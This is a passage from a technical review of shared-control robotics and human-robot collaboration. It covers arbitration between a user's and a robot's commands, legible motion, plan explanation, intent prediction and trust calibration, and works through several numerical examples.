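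Better goal inference would not help, because both routes lead to the same goal. It could even do harm, since a robot that is 80% sure of the goal would set α to exactly 0.5 under the illustrative rule above.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, describes the dilemma of choosing weights in a case like this. Similar weights are unsafe, but a much larger weight for the robot overrides a person whose choice was good, and a much larger weight for the person means that the robot no longer assists. He also proved that if the person's likely paths form a single bell curve and the robot's good paths form another, the best compromise is linear blending, a weighted average of the two centres. If either has two peaks, as the robot's do when there are two ways round a kettle, the average may fall in the gap between them.

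His own method keeps several possible routes for each party. It scores every pairing by how good the routes are and how closely they agree, then picks the best. Suppose the robot rates the right-hand route at 0.6 and the left-hand one at 0.4. Agreement is scored as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the person's route and the robot's. The person is going left, so d is 0 for the left-hand route and 2 for the right-hand one. The left scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and the right scores 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.08. The robot therefore helps the person go left, even though it rated the right-hand route slightly higher.

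A safeguard that ignores any command leading to a collision, the obvious fix for blending, can backfire. Trautman (2016) gives an example in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*. A robot is heading for a service lift, but a crowd waiting for another lift blocks its way. The operator hears that the crowd's lift is about to arrive and sends the robot straight ahead, knowing that the way will clear. The safeguard overrides the command as dangerous, and the robot instead edges along the wall, where it gets caught among the people boarding.

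The objection to averaging is sound, but the case for Trautman's replacement is weaker. His examples are thought experiments, and the 2015 paper reports no trials. His proof that the method is optimal assumes the robot has the right probabilities for what the person, the robot and everyone nearby will do, which nobody has in advance. He says the method needs no hand-tuned weights, but the agreement term contains a number for how closely the robot must follow the person, and setting it to 1 in the example above was a choice about arbitration.

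The danger of blending is also smaller in practice than a single calculation suggests, because the robot recalculates many times a second. If the person has somewhat more than half of the control, the arm drifts left, and a planner that looks for the shortest way round will soon switch to the left as well. The main risk is when the weights are nearly equal, because the sideways commands keep cancelling out until the arm reaches the kettle.

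A more modest approach is for the robot to yield some control when it must choose between routes. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, represent each of the robot's options as a spread of directions. When the options point different ways, their system learns to leave more of the control to the person. The robot can take more of it back once only one sensible route remains.

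### Helping before the goal is clear

Another weakness of blending is that the robot helps only once one goal is clearly more likely than the others. When ten tins sit close together on a shelf, that may not happen until the arm has almost reached one. Javdani and colleagues call this usual approach "predict-then-blend", and they replaced it with a method that helps with all the goals at once, in proportion to their probability.

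Some models of shared control treat the person's goal as a hidden part of the situation, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot looks for the action with the lowest expected total cost over the rest of the task. That cost can include a penalty for departing from the person's command.

The exact solution takes far too long to compute, since the robot would have to consider every command that the person might give, how each one would change its belief, and what it would do next. Hindsight optimisation, also called QMDP, replaces all of that with one assumption: after the next step, the robot will know the goal. It can then work out the cost of an action for each goal separately and average the results using its current belief:

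Q(b, a, u) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

Here x is the arm's position, and Q_g is the cost of taking action a now and then acting optimally for goal g.

Suppose the two tins are 40 cm ahead of the arm, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and cost is the distance still to go. Each tin is 41.2 cm away. If the arm moves 5 cm straight ahead, 36.4 cm remain whichever tin the person wants. If it moves 5 cm towards the mint, 36.2 cm remain if the person wants the mint and 36.9 cm if they want the other tin, which averages 36.6 cm when the tins are equally likely. Moving straight ahead is therefore better than heading for the mint and much better than waiting, whereas the blending rule gives no help at the same belief of 0.5.

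When the estimated probability that the user wants the mint reaches 0.8, heading for it has a slightly lower expected cost than going straight ahead, so the arm begins to turn. If the arm is already directly between the tins, no movement brings it closer to both. Javdani and colleagues show that in that case their method behaves much like blending, with help that increases in proportion to confidence.

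The method also handles goals that the person can reach in several ways. A robot can pick up a tin with many different grips, for example, and the person seldom cares which one it uses. Javdani and colleagues proved that, for a predictable robot, the cost of reaching the tin equals the lowest cost of reaching any single grip. The robot can calculate the cost for each grip separately, which keeps it fast enough to respond to the joystick.

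Scoring actions by their consequences should also keep the robot from hitting the kettle, as long as the cost function includes it. An action that hits the kettle would then have a high cost, even if it is a compromise between two routes. To save time, Javdani and colleagues have the robot follow the local slope of the cost instead of comparing every possible action, so it could miss a better route that starts in a different direction.

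Hindsight optimisation assumes that the robot will know the person's goal in a moment, so it assigns no value to gathering information about that goal. The robot has no reason to ask a question, wait for one more command, or move somewhere that would make the next command more informative. Javdani and colleagues consider this mostly an advantage, because the person is constantly providing information anyway and would be frustrated by a robot that kept asking questions or worked against them to see how they reacted. That seems right for a joystick in constant use. It is less convincing for someone who can give only a few commands a minute, perhaps through a switch or a brain interface, because a single question might save them a lot of effort.

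The method also assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not helping. In practice, users let go of the stick when the robot is doing well and push harder when it is not. In the 2015 system, letting go does not change the robot's belief about the goal, so the robot learns nothing from a person who relaxes because the arm is going the right way. The robot treats a hard push against unwanted help only as ordinary evidence about the goal. Other models account for users adapting to the robot.

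In their own tests, Javdani and colleagues simplified further. They calculated the future cost as though the person would stop giving commands and leave the robot to finish alone. This simplifies the calculation and protects the robot from errors in its model of the person. The assumption is odd for a theory of working together, but people in their study finished faster with this method than with blending. Many of them still preferred blending.

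### Learning how to help

All these methods need someone to supply the goals, the cost functions and usually a planner. This is practical for two tins on a shelf, but not for a whole kitchen. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly had robots learn some of these components from data.

Machine learning can simplify the controls. A robot arm typically moves in six or more independent ways, but a joystick has two axes, so the person has to keep switching which movements the joystick controls. In work reviewed by Hagenow and colleagues, Dylan Losey and colleagues used an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The first network compresses each action in a set of demonstrations into one or two numbers, and the second reconstructs the action from those numbers and the current state of the arm. After training, the designers discard the first network and use the joystick to supply the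 numbers. Pushing the stick forward might then move the robot's hand towards a jug, and once the hand is holding the jug, the same push might tilt it to pour.

The person gets a simple control for a complicated machine, but the joystick can produce only movements that resemble the demonstrations. If nobody demonstrated setting the jug down on its side, there may be no stick position that does it. Some later versions change the mapping during the task as the robot's estimate of the goal becomes more certain, so the same push can produce a different movement than it did a moment earlier. This is an example of the conflict between adaptability and predictability that Klein and colleagues warned about.

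A system can learn the arbitration rule through reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually favouring those that earn more reward, as the system built by Oh and colleagues does. Hagenow and colleagues found reinforcement learning in 20 of the papers they reviewed, 8 of them from 2024. The designer defines the reward instead of writing the rule, but the system needs a great deal of practice with a partner. If it practises with real people, it makes mistakes while they are sharing the controls. Simulated people are safer, but the robot then learns to help someone who behaves like the simulation.

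Diffusion models are another way to correct a command. In training, software adds random noise to actions from skilled demonstrations, and the network learns to remove it. To assist someone, the robot adds some noise to the person's command and uses the network to remove it. The result stays fairly close to what the person asked for, but is more like what a skilled operator would do. The amount of noise serves the same purpose as α. With no noise the command is unchanged, and the more noise the robot adds, the less of the command remains. This method helps in the kettle example because the demonstrations go left or right and never through the middle, so the network tends to pull an ambiguous command to one side.

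### Steering a general-purpose model

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It needs no list of goals, because the person can say "put the grape in the drawer". But such models often fail. In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) cite a public benchmark in which π0.5, a widely used model of this kind, succeeded in 47% of its attempts. In their experience, it usually interprets the task correctly and moves to roughly the right place, then misses the grasp or lets go too soon. A person with a joystick could correct these errors.

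*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and combines its final output with the person's command, using the blending formula from a decade earlier. When the person is not touching the controls, the model has full control. When the person uses them, one of three rules sets the model's share, α.

| Direction of the two commands | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement-based blending |
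|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| At right angles | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

The agreement-based rule calculates α as 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The person gets nearly full control by pushing directly against the model, and gives the model nearly full control by pushing in the same direction. Equal blending does not let the person shift control this way. Equal and opposite commands cancel out, which probably explains why people in simulation did no better with equal blending than with no help.

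The agreement-based rule also fails in the kettle example. The commands (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are at right angles, so α is 0.5 and the arm goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the user can escape by steering back the way the robot came. The rule also compares only the directions of the commands, not their speeds. If someone pushes gently because the cup is full, and the model's command points the same way, the model gets almost all the control and may still move the arm at full speed.

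Song and colleagues intervene earlier, while the model is still producing its movement. Their model uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step until they form a plausible short sequence of actions. They treat the joystick command u as an imprecise measurement of the action a that the person has in mind, and apply Bayes' rule again:

p(a | u) ∝ p(u | a) p(a)

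The model supplies p(a), the actions that would make sense in this scene. The other term, p(u | a), is a bell curve, so actions close to the command are likelier than distant ones. At each step of the generation, the software nudges the action towards the command. The width of the bell curve determines how strong the nudge is, so it is again an arbitration weight. The narrower the curve, the more closely the robot follows the joystick and the less it relies on the model.

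Suppose the model assigns equal probability to passing left and right of the kettle, and the person pushes only slightly left, commanding (−0.3, 1). Averaging this command with the right-hand route gives (0.35, 1), which hits the kettle. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives odds of 11 to 1 for the left-hand route. This is essentially Trautman's proposal, with a trained network supplying the probabilities that he had to assume. Song and colleagues build on it through *Robot Trajectron V2*, which some of them also worked on. Their method produced shorter paths than linear blending on a task with a drawer.

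The diffusion technique of adding noise to the person's command would not have worked with π0.5. At each step the model generates 32 numbers, of which the robot acts on only 8, and a joystick doesn't supply the other 24. Filling those with random noise made the arm jerk. Nudging a complete set of 32 instead cut a standard measure of jerkiness to less than a sixth.

Assistron also prompts the person for help. A small network checks images from the robot's wrist camera for signs that the hand is about to touch something. If it finds them just as the main model is about to open or close the gripper, the robot holds the gripper still, alerts the person through the screen and the joystick, and lets the person guide the grasp. The person can also step in at any other time. The robot and the person therefore take turns, and they share control only during the person's turns.

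### What becomes harder to guarantee

An engineer can check much of a classical system on paper. The goals are on a list, α has a cap, and a planner can test its path for collisions before the arm moves. Even the collision in Trautman's objection can be found with a line of arithmetic. With a large neural network, nobody can list the actions it might produce or predict where it will fail.

One difficulty is knowing how confident the robot is. The illustrative rule for α depends on a belief that the robot calculates from known goals, but a vision-language-action model provides no such number. Hagenow and colleagues describe early attempts to estimate such a model's uncertainty from the spread of its outputs, but they do not yet consider these estimates reliable enough for deciding when a person should take over. Zhou and colleagues say SAPS can fail when the model is "confidently wrong". Song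 and colleagues say their method cannot reliably correct the robot's course when the model has misunderstood the instruction and the robot is heading for the wrong part of the room.

Song and colleagues' calculation is approximate because it replaces the true distribution with a bell curve at each step and leaves out a derivative that would take too long to compute. The theory gives an 11 to 1 preference for the left-hand route, but because of these approximations the robot may not always follow it. Commands also take effect with a slight delay, because the robot keeps carrying out the previous sequence while the network produces the next.

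The most serious loss may be in directability. Under Zhou and colleagues' takeover rule, the arm follows the joystick, even when the movement is unlike anything the model would produce. Assistron assumes that the person wants a movement the model might have produced anyway. If the person wants to push a tin aside with the back of the robot's hand, but the model has learned only to grasp tins, the model will keep pulling the movement back towards a grasp. Song and colleagues suggest detecting such conflicts and switching to plain teleoperation, but they have not yet built this. Takeover also has a drawback, since the person gets no help with the arm's many joints when control is hardest.

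Engineers can add a safety filter after a learned system. One common type, a control barrier function, changes a command only when it would take the robot out of a region they have defined as safe. Hagenow and colleagues want this protection both during and after learning, but they warn that too strict a filter can stop the robot from learning anything useful. A filter can also override a person who has information it lacks, as at the lifts. And it protects only against dangers that someone has written down, so it could keep the arm away from the kettle but still let the arm carry the wrong tin to the table.

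## Models of mutual prediction: how each side anticipates the other

Someone who shares control of a robot arm can push the joystick against a bad command, but a person working with a robot at a tea counter has no joystick. The person has to infer from the arm's movement which cup it is reaching for, and the robot has to infer from the person's hand which ingredients they want. Both inferences require much the same mathematics.

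### Predictable motion and legible motion

In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished predictable robot motion from legible motion, which roboticists had often confused. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan describes predictability as an inference from goal to action and legibility as an inference from action to goal.

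To calculate either property, a robot needs a model of what the observer expects. The three assumed that people expect efficiency. Each path ξ has a cost C, such as its length, and the most predictable path is the cheapest one to the goal. For legibility, the observer has watched the arm travel from its start S to some point Q, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible goal G:

P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(ξ_S→Q) − C*(Q→G)) / exp(−C*(S→G))

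Here C(ξ_S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far, C*(Q→G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and C*(S→G) is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. The fraction equals 1 if the arm has incurred no excess cost on its way to G, and it shrinks as the excess grows. Shared control uses the same noisily rational model for the user, but here it describes the robot.

The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement, which lasts from time 0 to T:

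Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

The weight f(t) is highest early in the motion, because if the goal becomes clear only as the hand closes on the cup, it is too late for anyone to plan around it.

Take path length as the cost. The robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one cup at (3, 4) and another at (−3, 4), and the robot is going for the right-hand one. Both cups are 5 units away and equally likely at the start. After one unit along the straight line, the hand is 4 units from the right-hand cup and 4.82 from the other. The cost so far is the same for both goals, as is the cost of the whole trip, so these terms cancel:

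P(right) = e^(−4) / (e^(−4) + e^(−4.82)) = 0.69

If the hand instead moves one unit sideways, to (1, 0), it is 4.47 units from the right-hand cup and 5.66 from the left-hand one, and the probability that it is heading for the right-hand cup is 0.77. If it then goes straight to the right-hand cup, the sideways move has made the whole path 9% longer. The same move would lengthen the path to the left-hand cup much more.

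| Distance travelled | P(right), straight path | P(right), sideways first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

At constant speed, the legibility score is 0.77 for the straight path and 0.81 for the detour. The detour's advantage comes entirely from the first part of the movement. Someone who reaches for the ingredients on a hunch would start sooner with the detour, but someone who waits until they are 95% sure would start slightly sooner with the straight path. Moving two units sideways first would make the right-hand cup 91% likely by that point but lengthen the path by 22%.

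Software that searches for the path with the highest score produces a curve that bulges away from the other cup. Animators use the same kind of exaggeration to show what a character is about to do. Dragan points out that the software's exaggeration came from the mathematics and that nobody programmed it in. The score alone does not penalise a long path, so a planner also needs a limit on how much longer the path can get.

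### Exaggerating only when it helps

When there is only one cup on the table, a curved reach wastes time and gives the person no new information. Two recent systems use diffusion models to adjust how much the robot exaggerates its motion.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) built a system that can adjust the legibility of a robot arm's motion, or how clearly it shows the robot's intent. They generated a large set of curved paths, scored each for legibility, and trained a network to draw a path with any requested score. Someone still has to choose the score, which ranges from −1 for the most ambiguous path, through 0 for the most predictable, to 1 for the most legible. A second network turns the path into arm movements.

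In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automated the choice between legible and efficient movement. They trained a general network on 200 simulated demonstrations, then left it unchanged while training two small add-on networks, one on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the arm moves, the software draws an ellipse from the hand towards the target. If another object lies inside the ellipse, the software switches on the legible add-on. Otherwise, it switches on the efficient one. When the objects were well apart, the paths were more direct than those of the general network alone.

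The system ran on a real arm but took about five seconds to compute each path, which is acceptable if the arm plans and then moves, but too slow if its partner changes their mind halfway through a reach. Both teams also scored their paths with formulas based largely on distance from the wrong object. Neither asked anyone to guess where the robot was going, so although they can control the scores, they haven't yet shown that they can control what people understand.

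In shared control, the robot has no goal of its own, and the person must instead work out which goal it has inferred from the joystick. Someone steering towards a tissue with a cup nearby may keep pushing the stick after the robot has inferred the right goal, because the direct route to the tissue looks like the route to the cup. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for the robot's assistance to reveal its inference. An arm that must respond to a joystick 30 times a second cannot optimise a whole path, so the method scores single movements. The score L is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that a person heading for the inferred goal would make this movement, divided by the probability that a person heading for the most easily confused alternative would make it. The robot then picks the movement with the highest value of λL + Q, where Q is minus the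 distance left to the goal and λ sets how much clarity matters.

In the example with two cups, L is 0.82 for the straight movement and 1.18 for the sideways one, if distances are in the same units as before. The straight movement has the higher total when λ = 1, but the sideways one does when λ = 2. On a real arm, people gave 27% less input with the legible version, though the task took 12% longer.

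The robot also takes a larger share of the control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal. If it is confident about the wrong object, the person will see the error early from its motion but have less control to correct it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this case, which is the most important one for safety.

### From movements to plans

A person can see clearly that a robot is heading for the stairs and still not understand why. The problem then lies in the robot's plan, and in a difference between the information about the task in its software and what the person knows.

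Planning researchers give each side a model that lists the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires and does. The robot computes the most efficient plan in its own model. The person judges that plan by their own model of the robot and the task, in which it may look wasteful or even impossible. One remedy is explicable planning, in which the robot looks for a plan that reaches the goal in a way close to what the person expects, and accepts some loss of efficiency. The alternative is model reconciliation, in which the robot keeps its best plan and tells the person enough to make it the best plan in their model too.

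*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a case with Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block across the room, the robot's best plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know the rule expects the same plan without the tuck and sees no reason for it. Explicable planning, in which the robot follows the plan the person expects, is unsuitable here because that plan could tip the robot over.

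The person's model lacks three facts that the robot's model includes: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. The robot only has to mention the first, because once the person knows it, the shortest plan they can find is the robot's own. Mentioning only the second would make things worse, because the person doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso and would expect the robot's plan to fail.

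The software finds the shortest explanation by starting from the person's model and trying corrections, first one at a time and then in combination, until the robot's plan is the best one in the corrected model. Every correction must be true in the robot's model, so the software cannot justify the plan by inventing a fact.

However, a short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose a colleague later mentions that Fetch must lower its torso to drive. The person still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so the plan looks wrong again. The researchers call an explanation monotonic if no remaining difference between the models can invalidate it. Here, a monotonic explanation must state both that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso. There may also be several equally short explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI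 Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people valued some of these more than others, even when the theory treated them as equivalent.

### Doing the expected thing or explaining

Explanations take time and attention, so neither remedy is always better. In their paper on cognitive teaming, Chakraborti and colleagues propose searching for a plan and an explanation together. In an invented example, a rescue robot can reach a casualty in 10 minutes through the basement, 11 through the loading bay, or 14 by the main stairs. Its human teammate expects it to take the main stairs, and would need to hear two facts to make sense of the basement route but only one for the loading bay.

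If each fact the person hears adds the equivalent of half a minute, the totals are 11, 11.5 and 14 minutes, so the robot should take the basement route and explain it fully. If the person is busy and each fact adds two minutes, the totals are 14, 13 and 14, so it should choose the compromise, a slightly slower route with a shorter explanation. At four minutes a fact, it should take the main stairs and say nothing.

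The calculation requires the robot to have the person's model of it, in the same planning language as the robot's own model. The Fetch example assumes this is available. The calculation also assumes that the person can find the best plan as reliably as the software can. Nobody can observe what a person believes about a robot, and Chakraborti and colleagues call acquiring such models perhaps the hardest challenge in the field. One alternative is to ask people to label the robot's plans and train a network to predict the labels. The network then estimates how odd a new plan will look without representing why. That is enough to choose an explicable plan, but not to produce an explanation, which requires identifying the fact the person is missing.

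### Forecasting the person's movements

The robot's most immediate problem is predicting where the person's arm will be in the next second or two. A robot can do without predictions by slowing down whenever someone comes close, but then it keeps stopping and replanning. In *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*, Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020) used software to predict the rest of a two-to-three-second reach from its first second. They trained it on 100 recorded reaches and 100 recordings of someone holding still.

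The forecast gives an expected position and an uncertainty for each joint of the person's arm. The robot's planner penalises closeness more heavily when the forecast is less certain. In the simplest case the penalty is (σ/d)², where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast and d is the distance between the robot and the person's expected position. At 30 cm, a standard deviation of 10 cm gives a penalty of 0.11, and one of 20 cm gives 0.44. The robot therefore keeps further away from people whose movements it can't predict well.

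The planner also has terms for legibility, smoothness, staying near the robot's usual path, and keeping its hand where the person can see it. The terms can conflict. For example, the distance term pushes the arm away from the person, while the visibility term pulls it towards the object they are looking at. Jain and colleagues set the weights by trial and error and tested the planner in simulation by replaying recorded human movements. The recorded movements could not change in response to the robot, as they might if a person flinched or sped up when it approached. The test therefore left out the reactions that make two people reaching across one table hard to predict.

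### Recognising intentions

Predicting which object the person wants is often more useful to the robot than predicting the exact path of their elbow. The robot can do this with the goal formula given earlier, using the person's hand in place of its own. The software can learn the cost function from recordings of how people move instead of assuming that they take the shortest path.

Another approach uses no cost function. Tung, Luebbers and colleagues (2024), in *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration*, recorded people reaching for cubes and stretched the recordings in time until they lined up. For each cube, they calculated the average hand position at each moment and the spread around it. The method uses these to calculate how likely a new reach is for each cube. It takes a geometric mean over the moments observed, so fifty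 camera frames of one movement do not count as fifty independent pieces of evidence. This avoids the overconfidence that arises when a shared-control system treats every joystick reading as independent evidence.

The main idea in that work is to change the table rather than the predictor. In the earlier example, the cups were six units apart, and one unit of straight movement made the correct one 69% likely. If the cups were two units apart and still four units ahead, the same movement would make it only 54% likely. Tung and colleagues use the legibility formula to search for arrangements in which people's natural reaches separate early. The robot can move the objects, and an augmented-reality headset can show barriers for the person to reach around. With both methods, the predictor was about 90% accurate after training on half the data.

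This approach is inexpensive and could work with almost any predictor, but it shifts some of the work to the person, who has to reach around barriers that are there only to help the robot. The experiment did not measure whether people minded. People also have other reasons for where they put things in a kitchen or workshop.

### Learning one person's habits

The term P(G) in the goal formula is the probability of each goal before anyone moves. Engineers often make all goals equally likely, but a robot that has worked with someone for a week could estimate P(G) from how often they chose each goal. If this person takes the left-hand ingredient four times out of five and their hand moves one unit towards it, the robot assigns that goal a probability of 90%, compared with 69% if the goals were equally likely beforehand.

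Expecting the habit slows the robot's recognition on the fifth occasion, when the person reaches to the right. After one unit of movement, the robot gives the right-hand ingredient a probability of only 36%, rising to 61% after two. A robot that acts at 60% would go for the right-hand ingredient itself after one unit and get in the way. The better the robot knows someone's routine, the longer it takes to recognise an exception, and exceptions may be when the person most needs it to notice.

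A robot could use a language model to make initial predictions about people it has never met. Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, used language models to predict how people would respond in social situations. On three datasets, the models did about as well as purpose-built ones, but their answers depended on the wording of the question, and they made mistakes in spatial reasoning. This suggests using a language model to predict what a person is likely to want next and a motion predictor for the path of the hand. A vision-language model might also propose goals that no designer listed. For example, it could use an image of a duster to suggest that the person wants to dust the shelf, although the robot would still need a reliable probability for that goal.

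### Who will change their mind?

In all these models the person has a fixed way of doing things, and the robot has to discover it. But people change their minds, partly in response to the robot. Stefanos Nikolaidis, David Hsu and Srinivasa built a model in which the robot estimates how willing someone is to change their mind.

*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes a person and a robot turning a table that they are carrying together. They can turn it clockwise or anticlockwise, but cannot make progress if they choose different directions. When they disagree, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step, with a probability that depends on the person's adaptability, α. The person almost surely switches if α = 1 and never does if α = 0. The model assumes that people respond only to the last few steps, because they have neither the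 time nor the capacity to weigh up the whole history.

The robot cannot observe α, so it keeps a belief about it and updates that belief from what happens when it and the person disagree. Suppose α is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Turning the table the robot's way earns 10 points, turning it the person's way earns 7, and each step of disagreement loses 1. If the robot gives in at once, the total is 7. If it holds out for one step, the person switches with 50% probability, which gives a total of 9. Otherwise the robot gives in and the total is 6. Holding out therefore averages 7.5 points, which is better than giving in at once.

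If the person does not switch, the robot's belief that they are stubborn rises from 50% to 90%. Holding out again would now earn less on average than giving in, so the robot follows the person. If its initial belief had been 80%, it should have given in immediately.

Disagreement therefore gives the robot information. Hindsight optimisation does not account for this, since it assumes that the robot will know the person's goal after the next step. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the adaptation model to shared control, where the robot can allow for the chance that the user will adopt a better goal. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that, across several tasks, teams did better when both sides adapted than when only the robot did, and people trusted the robot about as much.

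The weak point is that the 10 and the 7 come from the robot's own model, which may not include the person's reason for refusing to turn the table clockwise, such as a wet floor on that side. The robot would record the refusal as stubbornness and give in, which is the right result here, but next time it would underestimate how open the person is to a good suggestion. The robot cannot tell from a single number whether someone will not listen or knows better, but it could often find out by asking why.

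### How well do the assumptions hold?

The distance scale in the goal formula implicitly sets how sharply the observer distinguishes efficient movements from wasteful ones. In the cup example, halving the unit of length doubles the numerical value of every distance, and the same straight movement then makes the right-hand cup 84% likely instead of 69%. Someone therefore has to fit the scale to real observers. The right scale may also change with experience, since a new worker and one who has watched the arm for a month may draw very different conclusions from the same ten-centimetre movement.

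People also disagree about what efficient motion looks like. A shortest path is a natural expectation for a dot on a screen, but Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa found that people differed in how they expected HERB, a two-armed mobile robot with many joints, to move. Dragan's thesis explores two responses. The robot can learn what a person expects from their demonstrations, or it can show them its own way of moving until they come to expect it.

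The observer's position also matters. Someone sitting at the end of the counter, looking along the row of cups, sees one cup behind the other, so the robot's sideways detour looks like a small change in depth and reveals almost nothing. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten legibility scores with what people guessed when they watched clips of a robot arm. The correlations were mostly around 0.5. People's guesses changed with the camera angle, but only two of the scores depended on it. One projects the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view before applying the formula. The other uses people's actual guesses. It matched people's guesses far more closely than the rest did, but computing it requires asking people about every path.

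Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) tried to get that accuracy with fewer resources in *SLOT-V*, which trains a network on labelled paths to predict which goal an observer will infer. The network worked on arrangements of objects that it had not seen in training. But the labels in their tests came from existing formulas rather than people, so the network learned to imitate scores that match human judgement only moderately well.

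A robot working near several people has to choose one path that works for all of them. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) score a path separately for each observer, counting only the part that observer can see, and then add up the scores. A robot planning this way may turn where a particular worker can see it. The observers in their model stand still and see fixed regions, which is more realistic for a worker at a bench than for one walking about.

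The hardest assumption to fix is that one side's behavior stays the same while the other side models it. A person who notices that the robot gives in after one step of disagreement has a reason to hold out for one step every time. The robot then lowers its estimate of the person's adaptability and gives in sooner, even though the person was willing to adapt before. A similar problem can occur at the tea counter if the robot waits to see what the person reaches for while the person waits to see where the robot's arm goes, so that neither starts making the tea.

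Adaptation can also help. A person who works beside an arm that always curves outwards will come to expect the curve, so a movement that was legible but surprising becomes predictable too. Tung and colleagues similarly suggest that, after enough practice with their virtual barriers, people might keep reaching in ways the robot can tell apart even with the barriers switched off.

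## Models of trust: how it forms, and how a robot might estimate and use it

In the table-carrying model, the robot estimates how willing its partner is to change direction. Trust is another hidden quantity that affects what people do. Someone who doesn't trust the arm at the tea counter will reach past it and fetch the cup themselves, even if the arm clearly shows where it is going.

### An attitude that guides reliance

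Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that comes before the willingness to depend on a machine. In their account, people form beliefs about a machine from experience, its display and what colleagues tell them. From these beliefs they develop trust, which is the expectation that the machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust shapes their intention to rely on the machine, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, a person may trust a robot arm to pour hot water but still pour it themselves because setting up the arm takes too long.

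The beliefs concern the machine's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers made it for). Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. If someone knows only that the arm has brought fifty correct cups, they can't explain a wrong one or tell when to expect another. If they also know that its camera confuses blue with green in dim light, they can turn on a lamp. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small, unpredictable fault harmed trust more than a large, constant one.

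*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) uses "trust" to mean a humanoid's own confidence that it will not cause an accident, calculated as 1 minus the estimated probability of an accident. A co-worker might like to see that number, but their own trust in the robot could be high even when the number is low.

### Right on average, wrong about the task

Suppose the arm fetches cups and pours hot water equally often. It brings the right cup 95% of the time. It pours without spilling 90% of the time when its camera is clear, but only 40% when steam has fogged the lens, which happens on half the pours. Its overall success rate is therefore 80%. Here are four people's expectations of it.

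| Person | Fetching a cup | Pouring, clear lens | Pouring, fogged lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the robot as a whole | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Separates the tasks but ignores the steam | 95% | 65% | 65% |
| Notices every difference but barely adjusts | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Matches the robot in each situation | 95% | 90% | 40% |

All four expect 80% overall, so a survey about the robot in general would find them all well calibrated, meaning that their trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See add two further properties, specificity and resolution, because trust can match on average and still mislead. The first person's trust lacks functional specificity, since it doesn't distinguish between the robot's functions. The second person's lacks temporal specificity, since it doesn't follow changes from one moment to the next. The third person's has poor resolution, since a large difference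 in the robot's ability changes it only slightly. Three of the four will let the robot pour through the steam too readily.

People learn these differences mainly by using the machine, which creates a feedback loop. Someone who starts with slightly more trust switches the robot on, sees it work and trusts it more, while someone who starts with slightly less works by hand and learns nothing new about it. Lee and See think this may explain why similar people often end up relying on a machine either entirely or not at all.

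They advise engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". A display could show how the robot has performed in different conditions. Sometimes a simpler, less capable robot may be the better choice because people can judge it accurately.

Johnson and Bradshaw apply coactive design to trust by asking what each party needs to know to depend on the other. At the counter, the person needs to know that the lens has fogged before the arm lifts the kettle, and the robot needs to know whether the person has a hand free to take over. A warning light and a camera facing the person might meet both needs, but the light won't help if the person has stopped looking at it.

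### Trust as a running count

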